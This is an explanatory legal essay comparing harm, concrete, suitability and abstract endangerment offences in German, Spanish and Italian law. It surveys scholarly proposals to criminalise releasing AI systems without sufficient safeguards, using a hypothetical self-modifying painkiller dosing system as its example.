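# Abstract endangerment offences for the release of dangerous AI systems

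## What is an abstract endangerment offence?

An abstract endangerment offence is the crime of doing something typically dangerous, even if no one is harmed or endangered in the particular case. Drunk driving is the best-known example, and a driver can commit it even on an empty road. Criminal lawyers in Germany, Spain and Italy have discussed a new offence of this kind for releasing AI systems without sufficient safeguards. Italy has since legislated on unsafe AI, but its Article 437-bis, in force since 30 September 2026, requires proof of a concrete danger.

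Abstract endangerment offences can be understood only by comparison with related types of offence. Each type exists to protect a *legal interest* (German *Rechtsgut*, Spanish *bien jurídico*, Italian *bene giuridico*), which may be life, bodily integrity, property, or something people share, such as public safety. The types differ in how close the conduct must come to injuring that interest before a court can convict. German road-traffic law has examples of most of them.

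### Harm offences, negligence and permissible risk

A harm offence is complete only when someone has injured the legal interest it protects. Under section 222 of the German Criminal Code, anyone who causes a person's death by negligence faces up to five years in prison or a fine. The maximum stays the same however many people die. *Defizitärer Schutz menschlichen Lebens im Verkehrsstrafrecht* (Mitsch, 2026) discusses a crash in Thuringia in April 2023 that killed seven people and badly injured three more. Five years was the maximum for a driver who had acted only negligently.

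Negligence means failing to take the care that a careful person in the same position would have taken, where that person could have foreseen and avoided the harm. What counts as enough care depends on the activity. In *Bestrafte Innovation*, a study of criminal liability for marketing autonomous machines, Münster (2022) looks for the standard in statutes, technical rules and the state of science and technology. On this account, breaching a special safety rule indicates negligence but does not establish it.

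Permissible risk is the risk that remains after due care and that the law tolerates because the activity is useful. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit still slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, but commits no crime by driving. German lawyers disagree about where this idea belongs in the test for negligence. Münster treats it as one of the limits on the duty of care.

A prosecutor under section 222 must prove a death, a breach of the duty of care, and a causal link between them. The defence can contest each of these. It may argue that something else killed the victim, that the victim would have died even if the accused had taken every precaution, that nobody could have foreseen the accident, or that the risk the accused took was permissible.

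### Concrete endangerment offences

A concrete endangerment offence requires proof that somebody or something was actually in danger, but not that any injury occurred. Section 315c of the Criminal Code, on endangering road traffic, is of this type. It covers people who drive while unfit through alcohol, and people who carelessly and in gross violation of the traffic rules commit faults such as overtaking improperly or speeding at a blind junction. They are guilty only if their driving endangers another person's life or limb, or another person's property of significant value. The maximum sentence is five years, or two if the driver caused the danger only negligently.

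To decide whether driving was dangerous enough, German courts look for a near-accident, an event after which an uninvolved observer would conclude that things had only just turned out well. The driving must have led to a critical situation in which it depended only on chance whether a particular person or object came to harm. In BGH (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this test to a man who had smuggled eleven people across the border in the back of a van and then fled from the police at up to 160 km/h. He overtook a car on a bend with traffic coming towards him. The oncoming driver braked hard and swerved into the entrance of a car park, and the officers following the van thought this had prevented a collision at the last second.

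The judges did not think this proved the danger. The trial court had made no findings about how fast the vehicles were going, how hard the oncoming driver had braked, or how far apart the two vehicles were when that driver swerved. The judges had the same doubt about an earlier moment when the van had seemed about to tip over, because the trial court had recorded neither the radius of the curve nor the angle of the van. They overturned the conviction on a separate procedural ground, so these remarks were guidance for the retrial. The remarks still illustrate how much work a concrete endangerment offence makes for a prosecutor, even when police witnesses were a few metres behind.

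The prosecutor must also show that the danger arose from the prohibited conduct. *Schemata*, a study outline for law students from juraexamen.info, lists this link as a separate element of section 315c. An accused driver can therefore admit to being drunk and still contest the charge by arguing that the other car was never close enough to be in danger, or that the danger arose from something other than the drinking.

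### Suitability offences

A suitability offence is an intermediate type between concrete and abstract endangerment. The court must find that the conduct was capable of causing harm, but not that it put anyone in actual danger. Section 325a of the German Criminal Code, an environmental provision, illustrates the difference because it contains both a suitability offence and a concrete endangerment offence. In juris's translation, which includes amendments up to November 2021, a person who runs a plant in breach of administrative duties and causes noise "capable of causing damage to the health of another" outside the site faces up to three years in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the operator's breach of the rules on noise, vibration or radiation actually endangers another person's health.

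For the lesser charge, the prosecutor needs evidence of how loud the noise was, how long it lasted, and whether noise of that kind can damage health. The prosecutor does not need to find a neighbour whose health was at risk. The defence can call its own experts to show that the noise was incapable of hurting anyone, and the court must acquit if it accepts their evidence.

### Abstract endangerment offences

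A defendant charged with an abstract endangerment offence cannot escape liability by showing that their conduct created no danger in the particular case. *Delitos de peligro abstracto en el derecho penal ecuatoriano* (López Ruiz and Pineda Champutiz, 2025) cites the German theorist Claus Roxin for the usual definition, under which the legislature considers certain conduct dangerous to valuable legal interests and prohibits it even where no concrete danger exists. Danger is the reason for having the offence, but the court does not have to establish it in each case. Constitutional principles limit the legislature's freedom to create such offences.

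Section 316 of the German Criminal Code, on drunk driving, is the standard example of an abstract endangerment offence. Rath's *Trunkenheit im Verkehr* classes it as one that protects the safety of road traffic. It applies to anyone who drives a vehicle in traffic while unable to drive safely because of alcohol or another intoxicant. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, and a driver who was only negligent about being unfit is also liable. The German text in lexmea's *§ 316 StGB*, stored in March 2026, matches the English translation.

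The statute sets no blood-alcohol limit, but the courts treat a motorist as absolutely unfit to drive from 1.1 per mille, or 1.1 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood. *Actio libera in causa bei schlichten Tätigkeitsdelikten*, a teaching case from Freie Universität Berlin, describes this as an irrebuttable presumption, so evidence of flawless driving cannot overturn it. Below the threshold, a court can still convict for what lawyers call relative unfitness if the prosecutor shows further signs, such as swerving. The threshold only makes it easier to prove that the driver was unfit. Section 316 does not require proof of danger at any blood-alcohol level.

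The accused can still dispute the facts that make up the offence. They can argue that the blood test was faulty, that the vehicle was on private land, or that they were not driving. According to Rath's outline, driving begins when the wheels start to roll, and a driving instructor who is drunk but gives only spoken instructions is not the driver.

Spanish and Italian law have close equivalents. Article 379.2 of the Spanish Criminal Code makes it an offence to drive under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and in any event to drive with more than 1.2 grams of alcohol per litre of blood or 0.60 milligrams per litre of breath. Article 186 of the Italian Highway Code makes driving a criminal offence above 0.8 grams per litre of blood, with an administrative penalty between 0.5 and 0.8. In either country, a prosecutor with a valid test result above the criminal limit does not have to prove that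 the driver nearly caused an accident.

One act can fall under several of these provisions. Hoven and Nehrig explain in *Verkehrsdelikte mit Todesfolge* that a drunk driver who kills somebody may be liable for both negligent homicide and endangering traffic. Section 316 applies only when section 315c does not. Section 315d, the German offence of illegal street racing, covers abstract endangerment, concrete endangerment and causing death in a single section. Taking part in a race carries up to two years in prison, and Universität Tübingen's *Verkehrsdelikte* (2025) classes that basic offence as abstract endangerment. The maximum rises to five years if a racing driver endangers someone's life, and the range is normally one to ten years if someone dies.

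Bages Santacana writes in *La tentativa en los delitos de peligro abstracto* that the most common reason given for preferring abstract to concrete endangerment offences is that they are easier to prove. He says legislatures have followed this reasoning so far that abstract offences are now standard in criminal-law reforms and concrete ones are marginal. His first test case is Article 379.2, and the others include drug offences, illegal weapons, pollution and money laundering.

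### Putting an unsafe medicine on the market

The proposals for AI concern a manufacturer who releases a product that many people will then use. The German ban on unsafe medicines is therefore a closer model than driving offences, which concern what one person does on one occasion, on one road. Münster singles out the ban's penalty provision as a special case within German criminal product liability.

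Section 5 of the Medicines Act (*Medicinal Products Act* in juris' English version, with amendments up to July 2023) prohibits placing unsafe medicines on the market or using them on another person. A medicine is unsafe if current scientific knowledge gives sufficient reason to suspect that its intended use has harmful effects beyond what is tolerable in light of medical knowledge. Section 95 sets a penalty of up to three years in prison or a fine, or up to one year for negligence, and also makes attempts punishable.

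Section 4(17), reproduced in Haufe's *Arzneimittelgesetz § 4 Sonstige Begriffsbestimmungen*, defines "placing on the market" to include keeping stock for sale, so a company can commit the offence before any stock leaves its warehouse.

The prosecutor must prove that the product was a medicine, that there were sufficient grounds for suspicion at the time, that the accused put it on the market, and that the accused acted intentionally or negligently. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any patient took it. The defence can argue that the evidence then available did not justify the suspicion, or that the side effects were tolerable for a drug of that kind, which is very similar to arguing permissible risk. The accused cannot rely on the fact that everybody who took the drug stayed well. Unlike section 316, the offence requires the court to make one finding about dangerousness, but that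 finding concerns the product and not any particular patient.

Actual danger affects only the sentence. If the offender exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury, or endangers the health of a large number of people, the case usually counts as particularly serious and the sentencing range becomes one to ten years.

### One dosing system, three outcomes

Suppose a firm sells hospitals a system that calculates and delivers doses of a strong painkiller. The system keeps learning from patient data after its release, and the firm has set no limit on what it can change, so it can change even the maximum dose. The accused is the manager who approved the release, because German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies. A real system like this would also fall under medical-device law, which has its own penalties, but the example is only meant to illustrate the types of offence.

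If the system raises a dose to a fatal level and the patient dies, negligent homicide is a possible charge. The prosecutor has to show that releasing the system without a limit was careless, that a careful manager would have foreseen this kind of outcome, and that a fixed maximum would have saved the patient. The defence might answer that the patient was already dying, that nobody could have predicted what the system would learn, or that the remaining risk was permissible in a product that prevents many ordinary dosing errors. An endangerment offence of any of the three types could also cover the case, if the legislature had enacted one for such systems.

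If the system prepares the same dose but a nurse notices and stops the pump, there is no homicide charge. There is no charge of attempt either, because German law has no negligent attempt. A concrete endangerment offence might still apply, though not section 315c, which covers only traffic. Under the near-accident standard, the patient was in concrete danger if only chance saved them, for example because the nurse happened to walk past and glance at the screen. But if the hospital had a nurse check every dose before delivery, the defence could argue that a safeguard had worked as planned and the patient was never in concrete danger. A suitability offence or an abstract one would avoid that argument, because neither depends on what happened at the bedside.

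In the last version, the system runs for a year and never proposes a dangerous dose. The manager has done exactly what he did in the other two versions, but there is no death or near-accident, so he cannot be convicted of a harm offence or a concrete endangerment offence. For a suitability offence, the court would have to decide whether the system, as released, was capable of producing a fatal dose. Experts would argue about what it could have learned, and the manager would be acquitted if, for example, the pump physically could not deliver that much of the drug.

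An abstract endangerment offence might prohibit releasing a self-modifying dosing system without fixed limits. The prosecutor would have to prove the release, the system's capacity to modify itself, the lack of fixed limits, and the manager's intent or negligence. The offence would be complete on the day of release, before the system treated any patients. The manager could argue that the system had fixed limits, or that the firm had only tested it in a laboratory and never released it, but a year of use without an accident would not be a defence.

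## Why do some criminal lawyers want one for AI, and what would it punish?

The case for a new offence starts from how hard it is to convict anyone of negligence when a learning system kills or injures somebody. A prosecutor needs a particular person to accuse, as well as the breach of care, foreseeable injury and causal link described above. If any of these is missing, the court must acquit, even if the machine plainly did the damage. Lawyers call it a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm and no human meets the conditions for criminal responsibility.

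In *La responsabilità penale del produttore di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* (2023), based on a talk for a course organised by the Italian school for judges and prosecutors, Fragasso rejects some writers' proposal to close the gap by punishing the machine. Italian constitutional law makes criminal responsibility personal, which presupposes a capacity for self-determination that only humans have, and she cannot see what purpose a sanction against an algorithm would serve. On this view, only the people who make or use the system could be punished.

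### Where a negligence charge can fail

To prove a breach of care, the prosecutor needs a standard of care, and a new kind of product may not have one. Münster points out that courts have nothing comparable to judge an innovative product against, and that the specialised firms that build it hold much of the knowledge about its risks. After an accident, a court can also easily assume that the maker should have known what the court knows now. In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024), Sachoulidou expects more rules and technical standards to follow from the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that imposes safety duties on AI systems according to their risk. But she worries that private industry will help write the standards with its own costs in mind.

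Causing a foreseeable injury is not enough to make someone negligent. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) describes an 1897 decision of the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, about a carriage driver whose agitated horses ran out of control and injured a blacksmith. The judges thought the injury was foreseeable but held that negligence also required a failure to take proper care.

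Learning after release mainly makes harm harder to foresee, because the system changes its behaviour in response to data its maker has never seen. It may also interact with other systems. Fragasso's example is trading algorithms that have suddenly disturbed share prices by acting at the same moment. For Sachoulidou, negligence depends on whether the particular accused could have foreseen the injury in the circumstances, so it cannot support a conviction where the system's own learning made the event unpredictable. She accepts an exception, proposed by the Greek criminal lawyer Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi, for someone legally required to supervise the learning and intervene if it goes dangerously wrong. Even that person must have real control, which someone passively watching an autopilot may lack because there is too little time to react.

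Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specific the foresight has to be. The manager who released the painkiller system described earlier could not have known which patient data would push up the dose, but he could easily have known that a system that could change its own maximum dose might one day set it too high. Münster argues along these lines, treating the maker's loss of control, the lack of experience with the product and the maker's special knowledge as grounds for finding a breach of care, whereas Sachoulidou treats unpredictability as an obstacle to conviction.

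Opacity makes causation harder to prove. Investigators can see what went into a machine-learning system and what came out, but often cannot reconstruct the steps between. Fragasso says that no scientific laws currently explain the behaviour of these systems in the way that proof of causation normally requires. In the hospital case, even if the records prove that the pump delivered a fatal dose, the prosecutor would still have to show whether the dose resulted from the design, the training, the hospital's data or outside interference.

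Better access to evidence would help in some cases. In *¿Cómo encaja el Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la UE*, the Spanish criminal lawyer De la Cuesta Aguado (2026) thinks criminal courts would probably need the power to make firms disclose patent-protected data. She adds that some systems seem so autonomous that nobody can establish how they produced a given result. Kızılırmak is more optimistic about cases where experts can trace a specific behaviour to an output or identify outside intervention.

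Another difficulty is the number of people involved, which the literature calls the problem of many hands. Different people may design, program, train, manufacture and monitor the system, and the customer's staff operate it. Each may have made only a small contribution, and the fault may lie in how the contributions combined. If a committee approved the release, the court must also decide how each member's vote contributed to the outcome. Fragasso warns that the search for a culprit inside a company can turn into a hunt for a scapegoat.

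A prosecutor who overcomes all of this may still face the defence of permissible risk. Fragasso reads the AI Act's safety rules as an attempt to minimise harm, which means the legislature has implicitly accepted some injuries. She imagines rules for driving software that aim to keep accidents below a stated rate. If a manufacturer followed the rules but its cars exceeded the rate, it would have to take further precautions, and in a serious case recall the product. It would not automatically be liable for the additional accidents. Fragasso doubts that any regulator would state so openly how many injuries it would accept. Sachoulidou describes the result as a responsibility gap "by design", and thinks legislatures will struggle to set the threshold while the technology and its risks are still unfamiliar.

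It is hard to say how often the gap has let anyone escape punishment. Kızılırmak discusses more than forty incidents involving autonomous systems but, outside a few cases in the United States, finds almost no criminal cases that examine these questions of guilt, care and permissible risk. According to Münster, no German case has dealt with criminal product liability as directly since the leather-spray and wood-preservative judgments of the early 1990s. The argument therefore rests on how lawyers expect existing doctrine to apply, not on a series of failed prosecutions. Fragasso predicts that producers will rarely be convicted for harm done by their algorithms unless criminal law gives up its basic principles.

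One response would be to relax the requirements, for example by presuming causation. Sachoulidou objects that this would violate the guilt principle, the rule that the law may punish people only for personal fault and in proportion to it. She would rather admit that a gap exists in such cases. An abstract endangerment offence is an alternative because it makes the release itself the crime.

### What the prosecutor would no longer have to prove

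An abstract endangerment offence simplifies the prosecutor's task most by removing the need to prove causation. The prosecutor does not have to explain what happened inside the system on the day of an accident, or show whether a better safeguard would have saved the victim. Nor does the prosecutor have to show that the accused could have foreseen a particular injury, because the required intent or negligence concerns only the system as released.

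Breach of care is harder to remove. Kızılırmak, citing Fateh-Moghadam's *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* (2019), says the prosecutor would no longer have to prove it. But Kızılırmak also says the offence would catch only manufacturers who had not taken adequate safety measures or tested the product sufficiently. A court would have to ask much the same question as in a negligence case to decide what is adequate. The new offence would directly punish the creation of an impermissible risk, which Münster observes is already the central issue under the existing negligence offences.

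How much the offence would help prosecutors therefore depends on how it is drafted. An offence of releasing a dosing system without a fixed maximum dose would leave little to argue about. But if the offence were releasing one without "sufficient safeguards", the parties would again dispute the standard of care and permissible risk. The defence could argue that the safeguards were sufficient because the law tolerates the remaining risk.

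The prosecutor would still need an individual defendant. Identifying one might be simpler, because the court would have to establish who approved the release rather than whose work led to the accident. But Münster notes that committee votes would cause the same difficulties as they do now.

Supporters have reasons besides ease of proof, and these apply whether or not an accident later occurs. Kızılırmak argues that the offence would give manufacturers a strong incentive to build their systems securely and carry out the necessary checks. Fragasso thinks that only criminal law can express how wrong it is to create unlawful risks to life and bodily integrity.

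### The German proposal

Sachoulidou states the proposal most compactly. The legislature would punish the release of "an AI system with unlimited learning possibilities and without sufficient safeguards", which she describes as setting up or maintaining a source of danger. She credits the idea to a 2018 essay by Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer at the University of Würzburg, in a volume honouring the judge Thomas Fischer. She also credits a chapter on endangerment offences that she wrote with Kaiafa-Gbandi and Nikolaos Chatzinikolaou.

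Kızılırmak, whose doctoral thesis Hilgendorf supervised, describes Hilgendorf's proposal differently. The forbidden act is placing dangerous products on the market without adequate safety measures, with no mention of unlimited learning, and the manufacturer is punishable only if somebody later suffers bodily harm or significant property damage. Sachoulidou does not mention this requirement of harm, but Münster cites the 2018 essay when discussing it, so it seems to have been part of the idea from early on.

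German lawyers call a requirement of this kind an objective condition of punishability. It is a fact that must exist before a court can punish the accused, but the accused need not have intended or foreseen it. Under the German offence of taking part in a brawl, for example, participants are punishable only if the brawl causes a death or serious injury, but the prosecutor does not have to show which of them caused it. For AI, the condition would presumably still require some connection between the product and the injury, since otherwise any injury would satisfy it. The prosecutor would not have to show that the missing safety measure would have prevented the injury.

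Hilgendorf seems to have proposed the offence only as an option for the legislature. Kızılırmak presents it as something lawmakers could do, and reports that Hilgendorf also wants a debate about whether it is necessary, because under the last-resort principle the state may use criminal law only where milder means are not enough.

The proposal also needs someone to decide which safety measures are adequate. Kızılırmak cites a 2017 text in which Hilgendorf discusses a body modelled on the TÜV, the German technical inspection associations. It would have a special approval procedure, monitor technical standards and control the release of such systems. It could operate as a state authority under democratic oversight.

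A 1971 alternative draft of the German Criminal Code shows what an offence built around approval might look like. Under its section on untested medicines, anyone who commercially sold mass-produced medicines without the testing agency's clearance would have faced up to five years in prison, whether or not the medicine was dangerous. Manufacturers would also have committed an offence by withholding essential information from the agency or ignoring its conditions on labelling and shelf life, and negligence would have been enough. Kızılırmak connects the draft with the trial over Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. That trial had shown how badly harm offences can work when a product injures people on a large scale.

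### Münster's case for using existing law

Münster considers a very similar offence but decides against it. Manufacturers would be liable for negligently marketing a product that was not sufficiently safe, as under the ban on unsafe medicines. Any later injury would be at most a condition of punishment. He thinks this would clarify the doctrine and simplify trials. He also thinks it would be more honest for the legislature to lower the requirements by statute than for judges to do so by stretching the law of negligence.

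His main difficulty is deciding what the offence should cover. If it applied to every insufficiently safe product, it would go far beyond the narrow, especially dangerous areas in which German law has so far used such offences. If it applied only to AI, the legislature would have to distinguish AI from related technologies and keep updating the definition. It would also have to decide whether to include highly automated systems or only autonomous ones, and whether manufacturers should be held responsible for attacks by hackers. Whenever the statute fell behind the technology, the release of some dangerous products would go unpunished.

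Münster concludes that Germany needs no new endangerment offence and that the signal from creating one would probably discourage useful innovation. He thinks that if an autonomous machine kills or injures someone, prosecutors can already charge those responsible for its release with negligent homicide under section 222 or negligent bodily injury under section 229. He would welcome cases that let the courts examine such releases. He thinks compensation alone would not be enough, because a company can factor in the expected payments when it calculates whether a product will be profitable.

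The courts would set the standard of care case by case. They would weigh the product's benefits against the number and importance of the interests at risk, the probability of harm, how far the manufacturer could control the system, and whether the manufacturer could correct it or trace errors after release. Depending on what was technically feasible, a careful manufacturer might have to monitor its products, issue safety updates and make the system's decisions explainable.

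This answer deals with the uncertain standard of care better than with causation. Münster expects that prosecutors might drop most cases because the causal links are hard to prove or each person's contribution is too small, but he still thinks the possibility of prosecution matters. His study concerns machines that act physically and considers sources only up to October 2020, so it does not settle what should happen with chatbots or other software without a body.

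### Italian and Spanish approaches

Fragasso is more willing than Münster to move criminal liability to an earlier stage. Italy's Consumer Code already punishes the marketing of dangerous products, but she thinks the penalties are too low to deter anyone. The most serious offence carries six months to a year of detention and a fine of €10,000 to €50,000. The Code's definition of a product also seems to cover AI only when it is part of a consumer good, such as a car, so it would leave out software supplied on its own.

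She therefore turns to Federico Consulich's 2022 proposal for negligent pure-conduct offences, which require no result beyond the accused's act or failure to act. A producer would commit one by failing to build certain safeguards into an AI system. A user would commit another by switching off the safeguards or failing to activate or update them. Fragasso presents these offences as a possible way to meet the duty in the then-draft AI Act to introduce effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties.

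Fragasso also discusses a model in which a firm commits a crime by disobeying an official order. An authority could order a particular firm to add precautions, do more training or testing, or deactivate its system. This avoids much of the argument about what counts as a sufficient safeguard, because the authority has already told the firm what to do. But the Consumer Code already contains measures of this kind, and Fragasso says they have not yet been applied in practice.

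De la Cuesta Aguado observes more generally that the AI Act contains no criminal provisions in the strict sense, and thinks criminal law will probably have to complete the European and national administrative rules. She also notes that the Act prohibits marketing and using certain systems but not creating them, so criminal law could in principle reach harmful systems before anyone releases them. Such an offence would apply earlier than any discussed above, but it would still have to be decided who should be liable and what mental state the law should require.

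She also considers "artificial intelligence" too vague and flattering a term for a criminal statute, which must describe the forbidden conduct precisely. She would use the Act's defined term "AI system", or preferably "algorithmic system", and avoid language that suggests a machine decides, creates or lies.

### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Forbidden act | Who can commit it | Mental state | Does later harm matter? |
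|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilgendorf, as described by Kızılırmak | Marketing a product without adequate safety measures | Manufacturers | Unspecified for the release; none needed for the harm | Yes, as a condition of punishment |
| Sachoulidou's formulation | Releasing a system with unlimited learning capacity and insufficient safeguards | Whoever releases it | Unspecified | No |
| The offence Münster considers and rejects | Marketing an insufficiently safe product | Manufacturers | Negligence is enough | At most as a condition of punishment |
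| Consulich, as described by Fragasso | Omitting safeguards, or disabling, not activating or not updating them | Producers and users | Negligence is enough | No |

Leaving the mental states unspecified matters because German criminal law requires intent unless a statute expressly covers negligence. If the offence required intent, it would not cover a manager who carelessly overlooked the lack of limits on a system's learning, and such managers may be more common than those who act intentionally.

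The proposals also differ in whom they would punish. Kızılırmak points out that Hilgendorf's covers only manufacturers that put products into circulation, while one person without a company can quickly create many AI systems and distribute them online. Only Consulich's proposal deals expressly with users. If the painkiller system had left the factory with a fixed maximum dose and a hospital technician had switched off that limit, the technician could be liable under Consulich's second offence. None of the other three would obviously apply.

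The proposals also differ on whether to punish the manager whose painkiller system runs for a year without proposing a dangerous dose. He could be convicted under Sachoulidou's formulation if he had the necessary mental state, and under Consulich's if a fixed maximum dose was among the required safeguards. He could not be punished under Hilgendorf's unless the system later injured someone or caused significant property damage.

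## What are the objections, and how are they answered?

### Punishing someone who endangered nobody

A manager whose AI system for dosing painkillers runs for a year without proposing a dangerous dose can object that he put nobody at risk. He can appeal to the guilt principle, because the court would punish him without finding that his decision had any bad effect, and to the offensiveness principle, under which only conduct that injures or endangers a legal interest may be a crime. Supporters of the offence can answer that his fault lies in approving the release. He made the same decision, on the same information, as a manager whose system killed a patient, and the difference between them is largely luck.

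Constitutional courts in Germany and Italy have accepted abstract endangerment offences, within limits, and the leading decisions concern drugs. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the criminal penalties for trading, supplying, buying and possessing cannabis (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 1994). Under its test, a criminal statute must be suitable for achieving a legitimate purpose, and no milder means may be equally effective. The burden on the accused must also be proportionate to the protection gained, and the guilt principle requires the penalty to fit both the seriousness of the act and the offender's culpability.

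The judges did not object in principle to punishing abstract dangers. But they recognised that a broad offence also covers people whose acts create hardly any danger, and that punishing those people can be unconstitutional. Their main example was someone who buys a small amount of cannabis for occasional personal use. They upheld the statute because prosecutors could drop such cases and courts could decline to impose a penalty.

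Ten years later the same court narrowed an abstract endangerment offence, driving under the influence of drugs. The offence applied as soon as a blood test detected the substance, because the legislature had assumed that cannabis was detectable only while it affected the driver. Better tests then began to find traces long after the effect had gone. In *1 BvR 2652/03* (2004), the Bundesverfassungsgericht therefore read the offence as requiring a concentration at which the drug could still impair driving, which it put at one nanogram of THC per millilitre.

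In Italy, the test is whether the legislature's presumption of danger matches experience. In *Sentenza 333/1991*, the Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) examined a law that made it a crime to possess more than an average daily dose of a drug, even for personal use. A Rome court, trying a man who had 0.389 grams of cocaine, had objected that users often buy more than they need for one day, so the quantity was poor evidence of dealing. The Constitutional Court replied that the legislature may decide which conduct to presume dangerous and where to set the threshold, unless its choice is irrational or arbitrary. A choice fails this test if it has no connection with what usually happens (*id quod plerumque accidit*). The daily-dose rule passed, regardless of whether the particular defendant had created a danger, because people who hold less are less likely to pass drugs on, and because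 small purchases force dealers to split up their sales.

The same court reasoned somewhat differently in judgment 225/2008, on the unexplained possession of lock-picking tools. It treated offensiveness both as a limit on the legislature and as a guide for trial judges, who should not convict for conduct that was harmless in the case before them. An Italian manager might therefore win an acquittal by proving that the pump physically could not deliver a fatal dose. A year without accidents would not be enough, since it would not show that the system was harmless.

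These decisions answer the objection to abstract endangerment offences as a category. A particular offence can still be challenged as too broad, for example if it treats a hospital pump and a music recommender alike. The decisions also do not support an offence without fault. In a 2024 book on criminal product liability for AI, Ibold considers whether criminal law should follow some civil-law rules and make producers liable for any harm their products cause, even if they acted lawfully and carefully. She thinks this would be effective but illegitimate. The guilt principle is rooted in human dignity, so on the prevailing German view better deterrence cannot outweigh it.

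Ibold also thinks that Hilgendorf's idea of punishing the release only if an injury follows conflicts with the guilt principle, because the accused need not have foreseen the injury. Other German writers accept such conditions, arguing that they only restrict punishment. That defence works only if the release would deserve punishment even without the injury. Otherwise, the accused is being punished for an injury that nobody has proved to be his fault.

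### What are "sufficient safeguards"?

A criminal statute must make clear in advance what it forbids. If it requires only "sufficient safeguards", a developer may believe that a warning to nurses is enough for the painkiller system, while a prosecutor may insist on a fixed maximum dose. The developer would not find out which view was correct until the trial.

Legislatures already use open terms in abstract endangerment offences. In 2017 Germany made it a crime to race alone, which means driving recklessly, at an unsuitable speed and in gross violation of the traffic rules, in order to go as fast as possible. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held in *Verbot der Verschleifung strafrechtlicher Tatbestandsmerkmale* (2022) that this wording was definite enough because the criminal courts could give it a precise meaning. They may find that harder with an AI offence, because they have decades of traffic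 cases to draw on but almost none about AI.

The usual reply is to tie the offence to safety duties that already exist in writing. The International Association of Penal Law (AIDP) recommends this approach in its recommendations on AI, adopted in 2024. Picotti (2024), the general rapporteur, summarises them in *Categorie tradizionali del diritto penale e intelligenza artificiale*. Under these recommendations, rules outside criminal law should first set the technical standards, the risks to prevent and the precautions to take. Legislatures could then criminalise intentional breaches of specific duties at any stage from design to supply, even if no harm has occurred.

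Picotti thinks the AI Act now contains suitable duties for high-risk AI systems. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data of adequate quality, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. But some of these duties are imprecise. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", so a court applying it would face much the same question as one applying "sufficient safeguards".

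Other duties in the Act, such as technical documentation and record-keeping, are precise but have little to do with danger. If every breach were a crime, a firm that sold an excellent pump with an incomplete technical file would be committing one. In its cannabis decision, the Bundesverfassungsgericht justified criminal penalties partly on the ground that illegal dealing was not "simply a case of disobedience in the face of administrative rules" but threatened important public interests. That reasoning suggests a legislature could make it a crime for a provider to give hospital staff no means of stopping the pump, but impose only an administrative fine for the incomplete file.

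The reply therefore works if the statute lists a few duties whose breach typically endangers life or health. Ibold points out that a national criminal law may not forbid a release that EU law permits, because the legal order must not contradict itself. German courts would therefore have to interpret "sufficient safeguards" in line with the AI Act and product-safety law. The duty of care would then be the same as in negligent homicide, and the offence would only relieve the prosecutor of having to prove harm and its cause.

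### Punishing before the danger is known

Legislatures punish drunk driving because long experience shows that it causes accidents. A new kind of learning system may have no accident record. Critics can argue that there is then no basis for calling its release typically dangerous, and that a presumption of danger not based on experience would fail the Italian test.

The AIDP's general position on early criminalisation supports the same conclusion. Its 2009 Istanbul resolution, which the AI recommendations refer to, allows offences of mere preparation only under strict conditions. According to Picotti, one of these is a clear and present danger to other people's life, bodily integrity or freedom. A suspicion that a system might one day learn something harmful would hardly meet that condition.

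Supporters of earlier intervention rely on the precautionary principle. Ibold accepts that the principle calls for state action even before a threat to fundamental rights becomes a concrete danger, so she sees no constitutional bar to an abstract endangerment offence for AI. The cannabis decision also gives the legislature considerable freedom when the science is uncertain. By 1994 most researchers rejected the theory that cannabis itself leads users to harder drugs, and in one survey only 2.5 per cent of hashish users also took other controlled drugs. The judges agreed that the legislature had originally overestimated the health risks. But they found no firm scientific basis for calling cannabis harmless, and they let the legislature choose between policies whose effects were still disputed.

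That precedent only partly applies to AI. Germany had an estimated 800,000 to four million cannabis users, and researchers who had studied the drug for decades disagreed about what the evidence meant. For a new AI system, there may be no evidence to interpret. The 2004 drug-driving decision also suggests that a presumption needs revision once technical progress makes the assumption behind it outdated, which may happen sooner with AI because it changes faster than blood testing.

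Ibold herself doubts that AI is typically dangerous. She thinks the technical risks of AI products are neither different in kind from those of conventional products nor inherently higher. This is a good reason not to punish the release of AI as such, but it does not rule out an offence for particular uses, because people may know a good deal about the possible harm without being able to predict what the system will do. For example, doctors know what an overdose of a strong painkiller does, even though nobody can say when a self-modifying pump will propose one.

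Well-founded suspicion can also take the place of an accident record, as it does in the German ban on unsafe medicines. The criminal lawyer Freund has proposed extending that model to all products. His offence would cover anyone responsible for putting or leaving on the market an object that is capable, or strongly suspected of being capable, of unlawfully injuring people. The maximum would be five years in prison, or three for negligence. For AI, the suspicion would need support, such as failed tests or known faults in similar systems. With that support, a legislature could defend precaution for a dosing system, but "unlimited learning possibilities" alone would be weak grounds for suspicion.

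### Would fines and compensation be enough?

Critics who invoke the last-resort principle can point first to the AI Act, which already allows authorities to impose large fines without waiting for an accident.

| Breach of the AI Act | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
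| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

Most companies face the higher of the two figures, while small and medium-sized ones face the lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million for a prohibited practice. Picotti observes that such fines may hurt a company more than criminal penalties would. But he reads the Act as leaving member states free to add criminal penalties, subject to the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

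Münster argues that a company may treat compensation as a cost. Supporters can extend this point to fines, whereas a manager cannot pass on a prison sentence. Sachoulidou raises many of the objections in this debate but still favours regulation. She thinks victims would have no remedy in criminal law if legislatures did not act, and that criminal law should follow the AI Act to maintain public trust in its standards and reduce legal uncertainty for the industry.

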